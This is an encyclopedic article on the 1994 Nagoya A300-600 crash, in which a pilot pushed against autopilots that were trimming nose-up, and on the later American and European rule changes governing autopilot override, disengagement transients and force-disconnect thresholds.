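# Certification rules on pilots overriding autopilots after the 1994 Nagoya accident

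## Autopilots, pitch trim and the accident at Nagoya

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to hold or follow a path the crew has selected. Pilots sometimes push or pull on the controls while it is switched on, and the certification rules for large airliners limit what may happen when they do. American and European authorities rewrote those rules between 1994 and 2007. The accident that prompted the change happened at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, when an Airbus A300-600R of the Taiwanese carrier China Airlines crashed on approach, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. One of its pilots had been pushing the nose down while the autopilots trimmed it up. The principle that a person must be able to overrule an automated system now also appears in law on AI systems.

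### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Pitch is the up-and-down movement of an aircraft's nose. Pilots of an airliner like the A300 control it using surfaces on the tail. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing, and the elevator is hinged to its rear edge. When the pilot pushes the control column forward, the elevator swings down, the tail lifts and the nose drops. The response is immediate, but the pilot has to keep pushing to hold the elevator down.

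Trimming takes that load away. On the A300, the pilot uses a thumb switch on the control wheel to tilt the whole stabilizer slowly until the column stays in place without any force. The stabilizer then carries the steady load and leaves the elevator free for corrections. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account of the crash, the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and a degree of stabilizer movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement. A stabilizer at one end of its travel can therefore overpower an elevator held hard the other way. The A300's engines hang below the wing, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up.

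An engaged autopilot normally moves the elevator to follow the selected path, then trims the stabilizer so that the aircraft does not pitch sharply when the pilot takes over. An aircraft is out of trim if it would pitch sharply once the force on its controls is removed.

### Disengaging and overriding

Disengaging an autopilot means switching it off. On the A300-600, a pilot could do this with a button on either control wheel or a lever on the autopilot panel, and either action set off a red warning and an alarm. A firm push or pull on the column also disengaged the autopilot, except in the landing and go-around modes. Once the autopilot was off, the pilot controlled the elevator with the column and the stabilizer with the thumb switch.

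A pilot overrides an autopilot by opposing it without first disengaging it. The A300-600 had a slipping coupling between the autopilot's motor and the elevator to allow this. In the landing and go-around modes, a push of about 20 kg or a pull of about 46 kg on the control column disconnected the motor and gave the pilot control of the elevator. The autopilot stayed on, and its motor reconnected as soon as the pilot let go.

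A pilot who overrode the autopilot took control of only the elevator. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the stabilizer remained under autopilot control throughout an override, and that the pilot's thumb switch had no effect on it. Suppose the autopilot is commanding a climb and the pilot pushes the column forward to stop it. The elevator goes down with the column, but the autopilot is still set to climb and can't use the elevator, so it tilts the stabilizer nose-up. The pilot has to push harder to get the same result, which brings more nose-up trim. For a while the two surfaces roughly cancel out and the flight path looks normal. If the pilot then disengages the autopilot, the stabilizer stays in its nose-up position.

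Airbus's crew manual described the override as protection against an autopilot that misbehaves, and briefly overpowering a faulty motor is sensible. Prolonged use was dangerous when the autopilot was working properly but in a mode the pilot did not want. From January 1991 the manual included a caution about this. But it also described a separate function, "supervisory override", which let pilots apply small forces to help the autopilot settle onto the landing beam. The commission thought that experience with this function might have led the Nagoya crew to believe they could override the autopilots at any stage of an approach.

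### The accident of 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya after dark, in good weather, with the runway in sight. The first officer was flying and had switched off both autopilots to land by hand. About two and a half minutes later, at 20:14:05 local time and about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which sits just below the thrust lever's knob. This selected go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, in which thrust increases and the guidance commands a climb. The aircraft levelled off and drifted above its descent path.

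The captain noticed within seconds and told him to disengage it. Instead, at 20:14:18, one of them engaged both autopilots. Neither man announced it, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish who did it or why. The commission thought they might have meant to select landing mode and let the autopilots recover the descent path. But pressing the landing-mode button could not cancel go-around mode. The crew first had to select a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode. So the autopilots engaged in go-around mode and began trimming for a climb while the first officer was already pushing forward.

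The flight recorder shows the two surfaces moving apart.

| Local time | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Pitch of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | Go lever triggered | 5.3° | 0.3° | 4.0° |
| 20:14:18 | Autopilots engaged | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° |
| 20:14:37 | Stabilizer reaches its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° |
| 20:14:49 | Autopilots disengaged | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° |
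| 20:14:57 | Automatic thrust increase | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes the controls | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° |
| 20:15:11 | Captain starts a go-around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° |

For part of this time the override seemed to be working. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the aircraft came down towards its proper path. The captain told him to push more. Three times the cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the thumb switch, which had no effect while the autopilots were on. The captain twice pointed out that the aircraft was still in go-around mode, but neither man managed to change the mode.

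The stabilizer stayed at its nose-up limit when the autopilots were switched off at 20:14:49. Two seconds later the first officer said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." Speed was falling and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was increasing. When it passed 11.5°, a protection called alpha floor advanced the engines to full thrust. Alpha floor is meant to prevent a stall, which is a loss of lift caused by too high an angle of attack. But with the stabilizer at its nose-up limit, the extra thrust pushed the nose up.

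The captain took over, pushed the column to its forward stop and briefly reduced thrust, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 20:15:11 he gave up the landing and added power again. Pitch passed 40° nine seconds later and peaked at 52.56° at 20:15:26, by which time the aircraft had probably stalled. It reached about 1,730 feet, then pitched down and hit the ground beside the runway at about 20:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever. Seven passengers survived, all with serious injuries.

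After 20:14:49 the thumb switch worked again. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the captain used it only in short bursts, which brought the stabilizer back from 12.3° to 10.9° in about eight seconds, and concluded that he did not know the stabilizer's position. He had few cues to it. Continuous trimming by hand set off a distinctive "whooler" sound, but the autopilot trimmed in silence. The trim wheels and indicators were on the pedestal between the seats, and the cockpit was dark. In August 1994, before the Japanese report was finished, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote to the US aviation regulator about the crash. The NTSB (1994) gave the stabilizer's limit as 12.8°, where the final report has 12.3°, but gave the same account and added that the aircraft had no out-of-trim warning light.

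### What the commission blamed

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors that caused the accident "as a chain or a combination thereof". Half of them concern what the two pilots did. The first officer triggered the go lever. The crew engaged the autopilots in go-around mode and continued the approach. The first officer followed the captain's orders to keep pushing the control wheel, despite its strong resistance. The captain misjudged the situation and took over late. Neither pilot adequately understood what the aircraft was doing during the recovery. They also coordinated badly throughout. The captain had told the first officer to fly at his own discretion, then gave him one order after another, and the first officer never reported how hard he was having to push.

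Three more factors lie in the design: the stabilizer could move against the elevator, nothing actively warned the crew that this was happening, and alpha floor made matters worse in an aircraft so far out of trim. The first factor on the list is also partly a design matter, because the lever was placed where pilots could trigger it during normal use of the thrust levers. Airbus had originally designed the missing warning, the trim sound, to work with the autopilot on. The British regulator then asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from autopilot flight altogether.

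Another factor was that the pilots did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the override function, which the commission attributed partly to unclear descriptions in the Airbus manual. One passage presented the override as a safety device and another instructed pilots not to use it, without explaining how to recognise when it was needed. The commission also judged the training insufficient for such a complicated system. The first officer's 1992 simulator record had a tick beside a demonstration of autopilot misuse in a go-around, but the commission could not find out how the instructor had taught it. The captain's check sheet did not include this demonstration.

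The last two factors concern a computer modification that Airbus had offered in June 1993. It would have made the autopilots disengage under a push like the first officer's. Airbus classed it as recommended, not mandatory, the French authority did not promptly order it, and China Airlines had not installed it. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* named the manufacturer and the airline, but the twelfth factor also concerns the regulator.

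French investigators disagreed with parts of this in comments that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission printed with its report. They called the manual perfectly clear about overriding in these two modes. They said every pilot learns to disconnect an automatic system that does something unexpected, and to trim away a heavy load on the column without thinking. They considered an unusually heavy column, held with arms fully extended, a plain sign that an aircraft was out of trim. They also thought it most likely that the first officer had engaged the autopilots himself without telling the captain.

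They had a point about the column, since the crew could feel the force for half a minute, but other crews had missed the same sign. The commission described three earlier incidents in which pilots pushed against an engaged Airbus autopilot and the stabilizer moved the opposite way. In 1985 an A300-600 pitched up to 24°. At Helsinki in 1989 an A300 reached 35.5° and slowed to 94 knots after its captain, too, had triggered go-around mode by accident. He and his first officer still believed that the autopilot was engaged after it had disconnected. At Moscow in 1991 an A310 reached 88°, almost vertical, and slowed to 30 knots, then stalled and climbed again several times before the crew recovered. Counting Nagoya, four crews in nine years is a poor record for a hazard that basic training is supposed to cover. The NTSB concluded that the Nagoya accident would probably not have happened if the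 autopilot had disconnected when the pilots pushed, or if an alert had told them that the stabilizer was moving.

### The documents that govern an aircraft's design

A new aircraft type has to meet a dated set of design rules, called its certification basis. For airliners in the United States, these come from Part 25 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations. In Europe, a group of national regulators called the Joint Aviation Authorities published the equivalent JAR-25, which the European Union's aviation safety agency replaced with CS-25 in 2003. The autopilot rule is numbered 25.1329 in all three. It is short and mostly states the results a design must achieve. Longer advisory material describes one way of complying that the authority will accept, but a manufacturer may propose another. Amendments to the design rules normally apply only to new designs. For aircraft already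 in service, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or modify them. The directive often makes compulsory a service bulletin that the manufacturer has already sent to airlines. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the French authority responded to the Nagoya accident in August 1994 by ordering the 1993 modification within 24 months, and that November the FAA gave 60 days to American operators of the A310 and A300-600.

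## How the certification rule changed between 1994 and 2007

### The rule at the time of the accident

In 1994, the only protection the American autopilot rule, § 25.1329, gave pilots against an autopilot they disagreed with was the ability to switch it off. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed replacing the rule, reprints the 1978 text then in force. Pilots had to be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" so that it could not interfere with their control of the aircraft. Each control wheel had to have a quick-release control on the side away from the throttles. Even after a malfunction, the autopilot could not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it hazardously off its path, as long as the pilot began correcting within a reasonable time.

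The European text in JAR-25 was nearly identical. According to the FAA, the only appreciable difference was that JAR-25 also required a warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengaged. American manufacturers already fitted this warning, because a general rule on system safety required them to alert crews to unsafe conditions.

Neither text addressed a pilot pushing or pulling on the controls while the autopilot was on. The autopilots at Nagoya switched off when the crew finally disengaged them, but neither text addressed what the stabilizer did in the half-minute before that.

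The gap followed from how regulators thought about autopilots. The FAA wrote in its draft policy statement *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999) that it had traditionally certified them as "conveniences to reduce flightcrew workload". The crew stayed responsible for the flight path, and the FAA expected them to notice if the autopilot flew badly and take over. Its July 1968 advisory circular on applying the rule dealt mainly with the effects of autopilot failures and advised that at least one pilot should monitor the autopilot at all times. The FAA accepted that crews would stay aware through training and procedures, a dedicated warning, or simply the feel and sound of the aircraft.

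Designers also assumed that a pilot who disliked what the autopilot was doing would switch it off before touching the controls. As a result, many autopilots had nothing to stop the automatic trim when a pilot pushed on the column, according to a 2002 report by an industry and government working group, which is filed with the FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997). The Nagoya crew had run into this fault eight years before the working group described it as common practice.

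### The Human Factors Team

The French and American orders of 1994 covered only the Airbus types involved. The FAA set up a Human Factors Team to find out whether other manufacturers' aircraft had similar weaknesses, because a new design rule would make sense only if they did.

The team published the FAA report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* in June 1996. Its members came from the FAA, NASA and the Joint Aviation Authorities, with three academic advisers from Ohio State University and the universities of Illinois and Texas. They studied automated airliners made by Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. They read accident and incident reports, research papers and pilots' confidential reports, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and researchers. They did no experiments or surveys of their own.

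Accidents were too rare to be a very useful measure, so the team also studied what it called precursors: incidents, common errors and difficulties that turned up in training. People in the industry had often told the team's members that a design feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. The team rejected this argument because most accidents have warning signs that somebody could have acted on. The team's method was suited to finding out whether a problem was widespread, but it could not show how often pilots overrode autopilots or how often doing so put them in danger.

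The team found that the problem went well beyond Airbus. Pilots of every aircraft type in the study reported being surprised by their automation, and the team repeatedly heard the same questions: why did it do that, what is it doing now, what will it do next? The team also found evidence against the assumption that pilots in difficulty switch the automation off. The Nagoya crew had engaged the autopilots, apparently because they were having trouble holding the descent path. In March 1995 the crew of a Tarom A310 tried to engage theirs while the aircraft was banking steeply, moments before it crashed at Bucharest. The team called such behaviour "contrary to current widely held assumptions about pilot behavior", and noted that designers and certification officials both relied on those assumptions.

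Several of its recommendations concerned autopilots. It asked the FAA to review the autopilots on all transport aircraft for their potential to produce excessive pitch or bank, hazardous speeds or other undesirable manoeuvres. The members had looked into this but lacked the resources and expertise to do it thoroughly. They wanted certification to include a search for features likely to lead crews into error. As an example, they said such a search might have found that a pilot pushing on the control column of an A300-600 could put the aircraft badly out of trim. They also wanted a group that included human factors specialists to revise § 25.1329, and asked for interim guidance until the revision was ready. The first subject they listed for the guidance was interactions between pilot and autopilot that create hazardous out-of-trim conditions.

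The team warned that treating any one of these problems in isolation would not make flying fundamentally safer. When the FAA proposed a new autopilot rule in 2004, it conceded that a single rulemaking could not correct everything the team had found. The proposal addressed six issues, one of which was the hazardous transients that can follow when an autopilot disengages, including after an override. A transient is a disturbance of the flight path not caused by the pilot's inputs or the weather.

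### The working group and the interim policy

In August 1997, the FAA asked an advisory committee of industry and government representatives to revise the rule, and the committee formed a new working group to do it. The FAA gave the group 18 months to write a text that American and European authorities could both adopt and that took account of recent recommendations on crew error and automation. The group held its fifteenth full meeting in January 2002, and its report reached the FAA that April, more than four and a half years after the task began.

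Disagreement over pilots overriding the autopilot does not seem to have caused the delay. Three industry associations nearly filed a formal dissent in 2002, but their remaining concerns were flight tests in icing and the sensors needed for speed protection. The dissent that went on record was mostly about the draft advisory material.

The working group listed eleven accidents and incidents between 1985 and 1999 in which the new rule might have interrupted the sequence of events. They included Nagoya, the A310 upset at Moscow in 1991 and two events involving the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The members called the list very subjective and would not say that the rule would certainly have prevented any of them. The list does support the Human Factors Team's main point, since the aircraft came from six manufacturers.

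The group decided against forbidding overrides because force on the controls might be a crew's last resort for regaining control after a failure. The FAA later added a second reason, that pilots might need to override the autopilot in an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The rule would therefore have to let pilots oppose the autopilot safely. The group also rejected a requirement for full envelope protection, which stops or discourages a pilot from exceeding limits of speed, attitude and angle of attack. Speed was the main problem in the accidents it had studied, and it saw little sense in protecting the other limits only while the autopilot was on.

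Meanwhile the FAA drafted the interim guidance that the Human Factors Team had asked for, and published it for comment in September 1999 as policy statement ANM-99-1. The statement said that pilots should be able to disengage the autopilot at any time without meeting unacceptable out-of-trim forces, and that the sudden load on the controls should stay below the design rules' limit for one hand. It also called for an alert before the autopilot reached a condition in which it might disengage with the aircraft badly out of trim. The FAA cautioned that automatic disengagement might not always be the safest response, particularly where the state of the trim could lead to an upset. That caution complicates the lesson that many drew from Nagoya, where earlier disengagement would probably have saved the aircraft. The aircraft is more dangerous for the pilot to take over if the autopilot disengages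 late, when the stabilizer is already far out of position.

The policy was not binding, and each certification office could decide not to apply it. In its 2002 report, the working group proposed cancelling the policy once the new rule was in place.

### What the new text requires

The FAA published its proposal in August 2004 and the final rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), on 11 April 2006 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule, Amendment 25-119, took effect on 11 May 2006. It changed the title of § 25.1329 from "Automatic pilot system" to "Flight guidance system", a term that covers the autopilot, automatic thrust and the flight director, which displays steering cues to the pilot. Seven of the section's fourteen paragraphs relate to override.

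| Paragraph | Requirement since 2006 | Previous American rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Quick disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels, and for automatic thrust on the thrust levers | Autopilot only |
| (b) | The manufacturer must assess the effects of a failure to disengage when the pilot commands it | Not mentioned |
| (d) | In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor transient | No graded limit |
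| (e) | In rare normal and non-normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a significant transient | No graded limit |
| (l) | The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force | Not mentioned |
| (m) | The crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, and automatic thrust may not create a potential hazard when they override it | Not mentioned |
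| (n) | Definitions of a transient and of its two grades | Not mentioned |

Paragraph (a) keeps the old protection, and switching the autopilot off remains the proper way to take control. Paragraph (b) covers failure of the switch. The working group considered setting a maximum probability for that failure, but aircraft varied too much, so it left the matter to the general safety analysis required for every system. If a manufacturer argues in that analysis that a crew could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, which they could do only by overriding it, the FAA expects a demonstration in flight.

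Paragraphs (d) and (l) both cover pilots overriding the autopilot. Paragraph (d) limits the jolt when the pilot's force makes the autopilot disengage. Paragraph (l) covers overrides in which the autopilot stays on, as well as the state the aircraft gets into before an autopilot disengages. The FAA's example was a "jackknife", in which the stabilizer and elevator work against each other, as they did at Nagoya. This becomes dangerous if the autopilot disengages, the pilot suddenly lets go of the controls or something else fails.

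The working group's draft of the paragraph said "unsafe condition", but the FAA changed this to "potential hazard" because "unsafe condition" is the trigger for an airworthiness directive in American aviation law. The agency declined to define the new term fully because it could not foresee every future design. Instead, it described a potential hazard as anything that could significantly reduce safety margins or undermine an assumption in the aircraft's safety assessment. By this description, an aircraft steadily trimming itself against the pilot is a potential hazard even while its flight path looks normal. The drawback is that manufacturers and officials have to argue over what counts as a hazard in each new design.

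The FAA also changed how the rule limits the force a pilot might have to hold when the autopilot disengages. The working group's version of paragraph (d) said that disengagement must not require "a significant force" from the pilot to keep to the desired path. The final paragraph (d) limits only the transient. The rule instead addresses force in its definition of a significant transient, which a pilot must be able to handle without exceptional skill, alertness or strength and without exceeding the force limits elsewhere in the design rules.

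Paragraph (m) applies the same idea to automatic thrust. A pilot may need to override it to change thrust at once, or because the switch for disengaging it has failed. The FAA cited a rapid, unexpected change in pitch as one hazard to avoid on aircraft with engines mounted below the wing.

The two grades of transient correspond to the "minor" and "major" failures in the FAA's general guidance on system safety. A minor transient leaves safety margins largely intact and may slightly increase the crew's work or cause some discomfort in the cabin. A significant one may reduce those margins considerably and injure people, though not fatally. The grade allowed depends on the conditions. Normal conditions include moderate turbulence and most icing. "Rare normal" conditions are severe but foreseeable, such as severe turbulence or windshear. "Non-normal" conditions involve failures, such as the loss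 of an engine.

Canada's aviation authority objected to including injuries in a definition because it thought people would interpret the wording in different ways, and it preferred to leave the judgement to certification specialists. The FAA kept the wording because it wanted decisions to depend less on individual specialists. Another commenter complained that the draft made every minor transient sound abrupt and uncomfortable. According to the Federal Register, the FAA made no change in response, but the final definition drops the word "abrupt" and says only that such a transient "may involve" discomfort.

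### Whether an override is a normal event

The sharpest dispute was over the word "normal". In its draft proposal, the FAA described an automatic disengagement caused by an override as a "normal condition". At a meeting in Toulouse in February 2004, a member of the working group strongly disagreed, fearing that manufacturers and officials would come to treat pushing on the controls as an ordinary way to switch off an autopilot.

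The classification determined which of the two limits on transients applied. If an override counted as non-normal, paragraph (e) would allow an autopilot to respond to a pilot's push with a jolt severe enough to injure passengers. The FAA wanted the response to be as mild as possible, which meant applying paragraph (d). It agreed to change the wording, however, reasoning that a condition is something like weather or a failure, whereas an override is something a pilot does. The published proposal therefore called an override a normal "event" and added that it was not the preferred way to disengage the autopilot.

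In its comments on the proposal, Dassault Aviation, the French maker of Falcon business jets, objected to calling a pilot's override of the autopilot normal. It argued that aircraft certified under the existing rules had an excellent safety record, and that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the autopilot correctly, which required knowing the system and following the right procedures. But Dassault also accepted that aircraft were becoming more automated, that newer technology made some protection against overrides feasible, and that reasonable steps to provide it would make future aircraft safer.

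The FAA replied in the Federal Register that an override of an engaged system had been the initiating event in several accidents and incidents over the previous 15 years. Pilots learn to disengage the system first, but some still don't. A pilot might override it to avoid oncoming traffic, or to "assist" an autopilot that does not seem to be working properly. The FAA held that the result must not endanger the people on board, whatever the pilot's reason, and left the rule unchanged.

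Dassault was right that crews should know their systems, but that does not settle how an aircraft should behave when they make a mistake. The record favoured the FAA, since the pilots at Nagoya had training and a manual containing a caution, and at least three other crews had pushed against an Airbus autopilot in the nine years before the accident. The working group's list also included two events from 1999 involving Dassault's own Falcon 900. The worry raised at Toulouse is stronger, because an override that always works smoothly could teach pilots to rely on it. Neither the member nor the FAA offered evidence on this.

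After the FAA's decision, designers could no longer show that an autopilot was safe by assuming that the crew would press the button first. The draft advisory material suggested stopping the automatic trim from moving while a pilot applies force to the column, which would need a new force sensor on some aircraft. A manufacturer could also have the autopilot disengage at a set force, provided the transient stayed minor. The rule requires neither solution and doesn't specify a figure for the force.

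### The cost-benefit case

American agencies have to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its costs. The FAA concluded that new large airliners either met the requirements already or would need only minor changes. No one was then building regional jets or turboprops of this class in the United States, so nearly all the cost fell on American makers of business jets. The Federal Register gives these estimates:

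| Item | Design and testing, per aircraft type | Each aircraft built |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor for autopilot override | $200,000 | $12,000 |
| Speed protection | $210,000 | $40,000 |
| Alerts and indications | $120,000 | Minimal |
| Total | $530,000 | $52,000 |

The FAA estimated the total cost at $116.5 million for four new types over ten years of production, which implies about 2,200 aircraft. On these figures, the override provisions account for about $27 million and speed protection for most of the rest. The sensor estimates match those the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, gave the working group. The spaces for other companies' figures in the working group's report are blank.

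The benefits were much harder to estimate. The FAA valued an accident at $40 million, counting ten deaths at $3 million each and a $10 million aircraft. It then calculated how many accidents the rule would have to prevent over 34 years to cover its cost. This break-even point, which is not a forecast, was seven accidents with future sums discounted at 7% a year and four at 3%.

The FAA's argument that the rule could plausibly prevent seven accidents is weak. Over 20 years it had found four incidents in which a business jet's autopilot disconnected or its pilots used improper procedures, a rate that would produce about seven in 34 years. To break even at a 7% discount rate, the rule would have to prevent all seven, and each would otherwise have had to be a catastrophic accident. None of the four incidents had been one. The FAA thought they could just as easily have been accidents, and it expected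 the risk to grow as business jets acquired more complex autopilots, but it admitted that the rule might not have prevented the four incidents. In 2004 it had used only a 3% discount rate, at which the rule had to prevent four accidents to break even, comfortably fewer than the seven events expected.

The FAA also said that there had been no directly comparable accident to a business jet in those 20 years, but the working group's list includes one, to a Falcon 900 at Bucharest in September 1999. The FAA may have left it out because it was estimating costs for American manufacturers, and Dassault, which makes the Falcon, is French. The agency also counted no benefit from large airliners, because they already met the key provisions voluntarily. This is a larger gap, since it leaves Nagoya, the main reason for the rulemaking, out of the calculation. The FAA separately cited the airliner record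 as a reason to act despite the uncertainty, and that record supports the rule better than the calculation does.

### Two recommendations with the wrong accidents

The introduction to the 2006 rule in the Federal Register wrongly describes NTSB recommendation A-92-035 as "a result of" the Nagoya accident. The NTSB puts the year in each recommendation's number, so this one dates from 1992, two years before the crash. It also asked for guidance on a different problem, autopilot failures that tip an aircraft over too slowly for the crew to notice. At Nagoya, the autopilots were working and the crew could feel them pushing back.

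The FAA's 1999 policy statement points to the real origin, an incident that the NTSB began investigating in 1991. A crew cruising at 31,000 feet noticed failure lights on their navigation system and found the aircraft banking steeply to the right. They lost about 10,000 feet and came close to the speed of sound before they recovered. The FAA then gives the NTSB's concern in almost the same words as A-92-035. The statement does not name the flight, but the working group's list has a likely match, an Evergreen International Airlines Boeing 747 near Thunder Bay, Ontario, on 12 December 1991.

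The 2006 text also attributes recommendation A-98-098 to the wrong accident, in which an American Airlines MD-80 clipped trees on approach in November 1995. The recommendation asked for an audible warning when bank or pitch exceeds the autopilot's command limits, which would not help a crew descending too low. The NTSB issued it after a Comair EMB-120 crashed in icing near Monroe, Michigan, in January 1997.

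The 2004 proposal suggests how this mistake happened. It described the Nagoya accident, the MD-80 accident and an MD-11 accident, then on the next page listed three NTSB recommendations without saying where they came from. The 2006 text pairs the accidents with the recommendations in the order they were listed, but only the MD-11 pairing is correct. Neither document lists a recommendation from the NTSB's 1994 letter about Nagoya. The mistake does not weaken the connection between Nagoya and the rule, because the accident influenced the rule mainly through the Human Factors Team.

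### Adoption in Europe and the current wording

The Joint Aviation Authorities had proposed the working group's text for JAR-25 without changes. Boeing pointed out every place where the American proposal differed from that text. The FAA answered that the two rules would have the same effect, which was what the authorities meant by harmonization. By then the European Union's new safety agency, EASA, was taking over the work. It put the rule out for consultation as NPA 18-2006 and adopted it in December 2007 in Amendment 4 to CS-25.

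The American rule has not changed since 2006. On 10 June 2026, the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, listed no later amendment to *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*. The FAA has replaced the guidance that accompanied the 2006 rule, Advisory Circular 25.1329-1B, with 25.1329-1C.

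## How force on the controls releases the autopilot

On many airliners, a pilot can switch the autopilot off by pushing or pulling hard enough on the control column. This feature, called a force disconnect, is a backup for a pilot who has forgotten that the autopilot is on or has no time to reach for the switch.

### From push to release

The aircraft first has to detect that a pilot is opposing the autopilot. A sensor can measure the force on the column or wheel, or a computer can compare the elevator position the pilot commands with the one the autopilot commands and treat a large gap as opposition. Older A300s used a switch on the autopilot's pitch torque limiter, which caps how hard the autopilot's motor can push.

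The computer then compares the force or the gap with a threshold. A designer can add a short time delay so that a brief knock does not disengage the autopilot. Once the push exceeds the threshold for long enough, the autopilot disengages, its motor releases the elevator and a warning sounds.

A force disconnect does nothing on an ordinary flight, so a broken one can go unnoticed until a pilot needs it. *Autopilot overriding protection* (1996), an order from the French civil aviation authority (DGAC), required airlines to rewire older A300s and test the modified system every 4,000 flight hours by overpowering the pitch motor. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 Airplanes* (2007) added repeated tests to an earlier American order that had required only the rewiring.

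### What a manufacturer has to provide

The airliner rule, § 25.1329, limits the hazard an override may create but does not require the autopilot to disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls. The FAA's accompanying advisory circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes two acceptable designs.

In one design, the autopilot disengages when either pilot, or both together, apply a "significant" force. The FAA tells manufacturers to read this as a force consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot. In the other design, the autopilot stays engaged however much force the pilot applies. The manufacturer must then show that the override creates no potential hazard, even if the pilot holds the force for some time and then abruptly lets go. The rule's limits on transients apply to both designs when the autopilot disengages, and a manufacturer may rely partly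 on an alert and a crew procedure to keep the effects within those limits.

The limits on transients and hazards are law, but the FAA's statement that an autopilot should disengage under a significant force is only advice. Investigators had asked for more on the Airbus types. Four months after the Nagoya accident, the NTSB recommended that the autopilots on the A300 and A310 disconnect in response to a specified input to the flight controls or trim, at any altitude and in any mode. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission wanted Airbus to review the disconnect and override functions so that crews could safely take control at any height by applying more than a certain force. An industry programme to reduce loss-of-control accidents set a looser goal for all new designs. According to SKYbrary's *SE032*, the programme wanted autopilots to yield control to significant manual forces, giving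 force disconnects only as an example.

With the second design, the autopilot can stay on safely while a pilot pulls hard to avoid a collision, so the crew does not have to re-engage it afterwards. But the autopilot may still be steering back toward the old path, which is why the manufacturer has to show more for this design.

### The rule for helicopters

For large helicopters, by contrast, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), § 29.1329, requires an autopilot that one pilot can overpower "to allow control of the rotorcraft". It separately requires a way for each pilot to disengage the system or any malfunctioning part of it.

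The rule for airliners has no equivalent sentence about the flight controls. It limits the harm an override may cause but does not require that the override succeed. An autopilot too strong for a pilot to overpower would probably fail certification anyway, because the FAA expects crews to be able to override it in an emergency. But manufacturers have to infer this requirement, whereas the helicopter rule explicitly requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

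The helicopter rule is weaker on the effects of an override. It bars hazardous loads and deviations in general terms, but it does not grade the jolt at disengagement or specifically address what the autopilot does while the pilot is overpowering it. These omissions matter because the first officer of the A300-600 at Nagoya overpowered the elevator motor without help and still could not control the aircraft. An official could have argued that such a design did not meet the words "to allow control", but it would have passed a test of pilot strength alone.

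### Choosing the force

A lower force threshold lets a pilot take over more easily, but it also leads to more nuisance disengagements, in which the autopilot switches off because of a bump or light touch not meant as a command. The FAA says the autopilot should not switch off when, for example, a pilot gently knocks the column while getting into or out of the seat during cruise.

The only figure in the FAA's guidance circular is 25 pounds (about 11 kg) of force at the column or wheel, which the agency describes as significant on some aircraft types outside approach operations. To reduce nuisance disengagements, it has accepted higher forces on some aircraft for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds. It adds that the right force for a sidestick may be different.

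A higher force threshold makes sense near the ground, where pilots are likely to have their hands on the controls and an unwanted disengagement leaves them little height in which to react. But a pilot who wants to take over near the ground also has less time to notice that a push has not been hard enough. The FAA leaves manufacturers to balance these risks for each aircraft.

The forces on two airliners show how far the choices can differ.

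| System | Force on the column | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1011, pitch computer A | 15 lb (7 kg) | Releases the selected pitch function; autopilot stays on |
| Lockheed L-1011, pitch computer B on the aircraft that crashed in 1972 | 20 lb (9 kg) | Same |
| FAA guidance, some types, away from approach | 25 lb (11 kg) | Autopilot disengages |
| A300-600, where the force disconnect works | 33 lb (15 kg) | Autopilot disengages |
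| A300-600 at Nagoya, in landing or go-around mode | 44 lb (20 kg) push, 101 lb (46 kg) pull | Pilot controls the elevator; autopilot stays on |

The FAA warns that the force needed to disengage an autopilot may differ from the force needed to move the elevator against it. Designers set the disengagement force in a sensor or computer, while the force needed to move the elevator depends on how firmly the autopilot's motor holds it. On the A300-600, a 15 kg push disengaged the autopilot in most modes, before the pilot reached the 20 kg needed to overpower the motor. In landing and go-around modes, pushing did not disengage the autopilot, so a pilot who pushed with 20 kg moved the elevator with the autopilot still on. The same happens in any design that sets the disengagement force above the force needed to move the elevator, and the designer has to make sure that nothing dangerous happens between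 the two forces.

### The A300-600 before and after modification

Because of the 1985 incident, which began when the autopilot changed to altitude-hold mode, Airbus modified the A300-600 so that the autopilot disengaged when a pilot applied at least 15 kg of force to the column in pitch. The Japanese-language original of the Nagoya report, published by the Japan Transport Safety Board, describes this change, Modification 7187, which the DGAC approved in March 1988. The change did not apply in go-around mode or during the final part of an automatic landing, below 400 feet.

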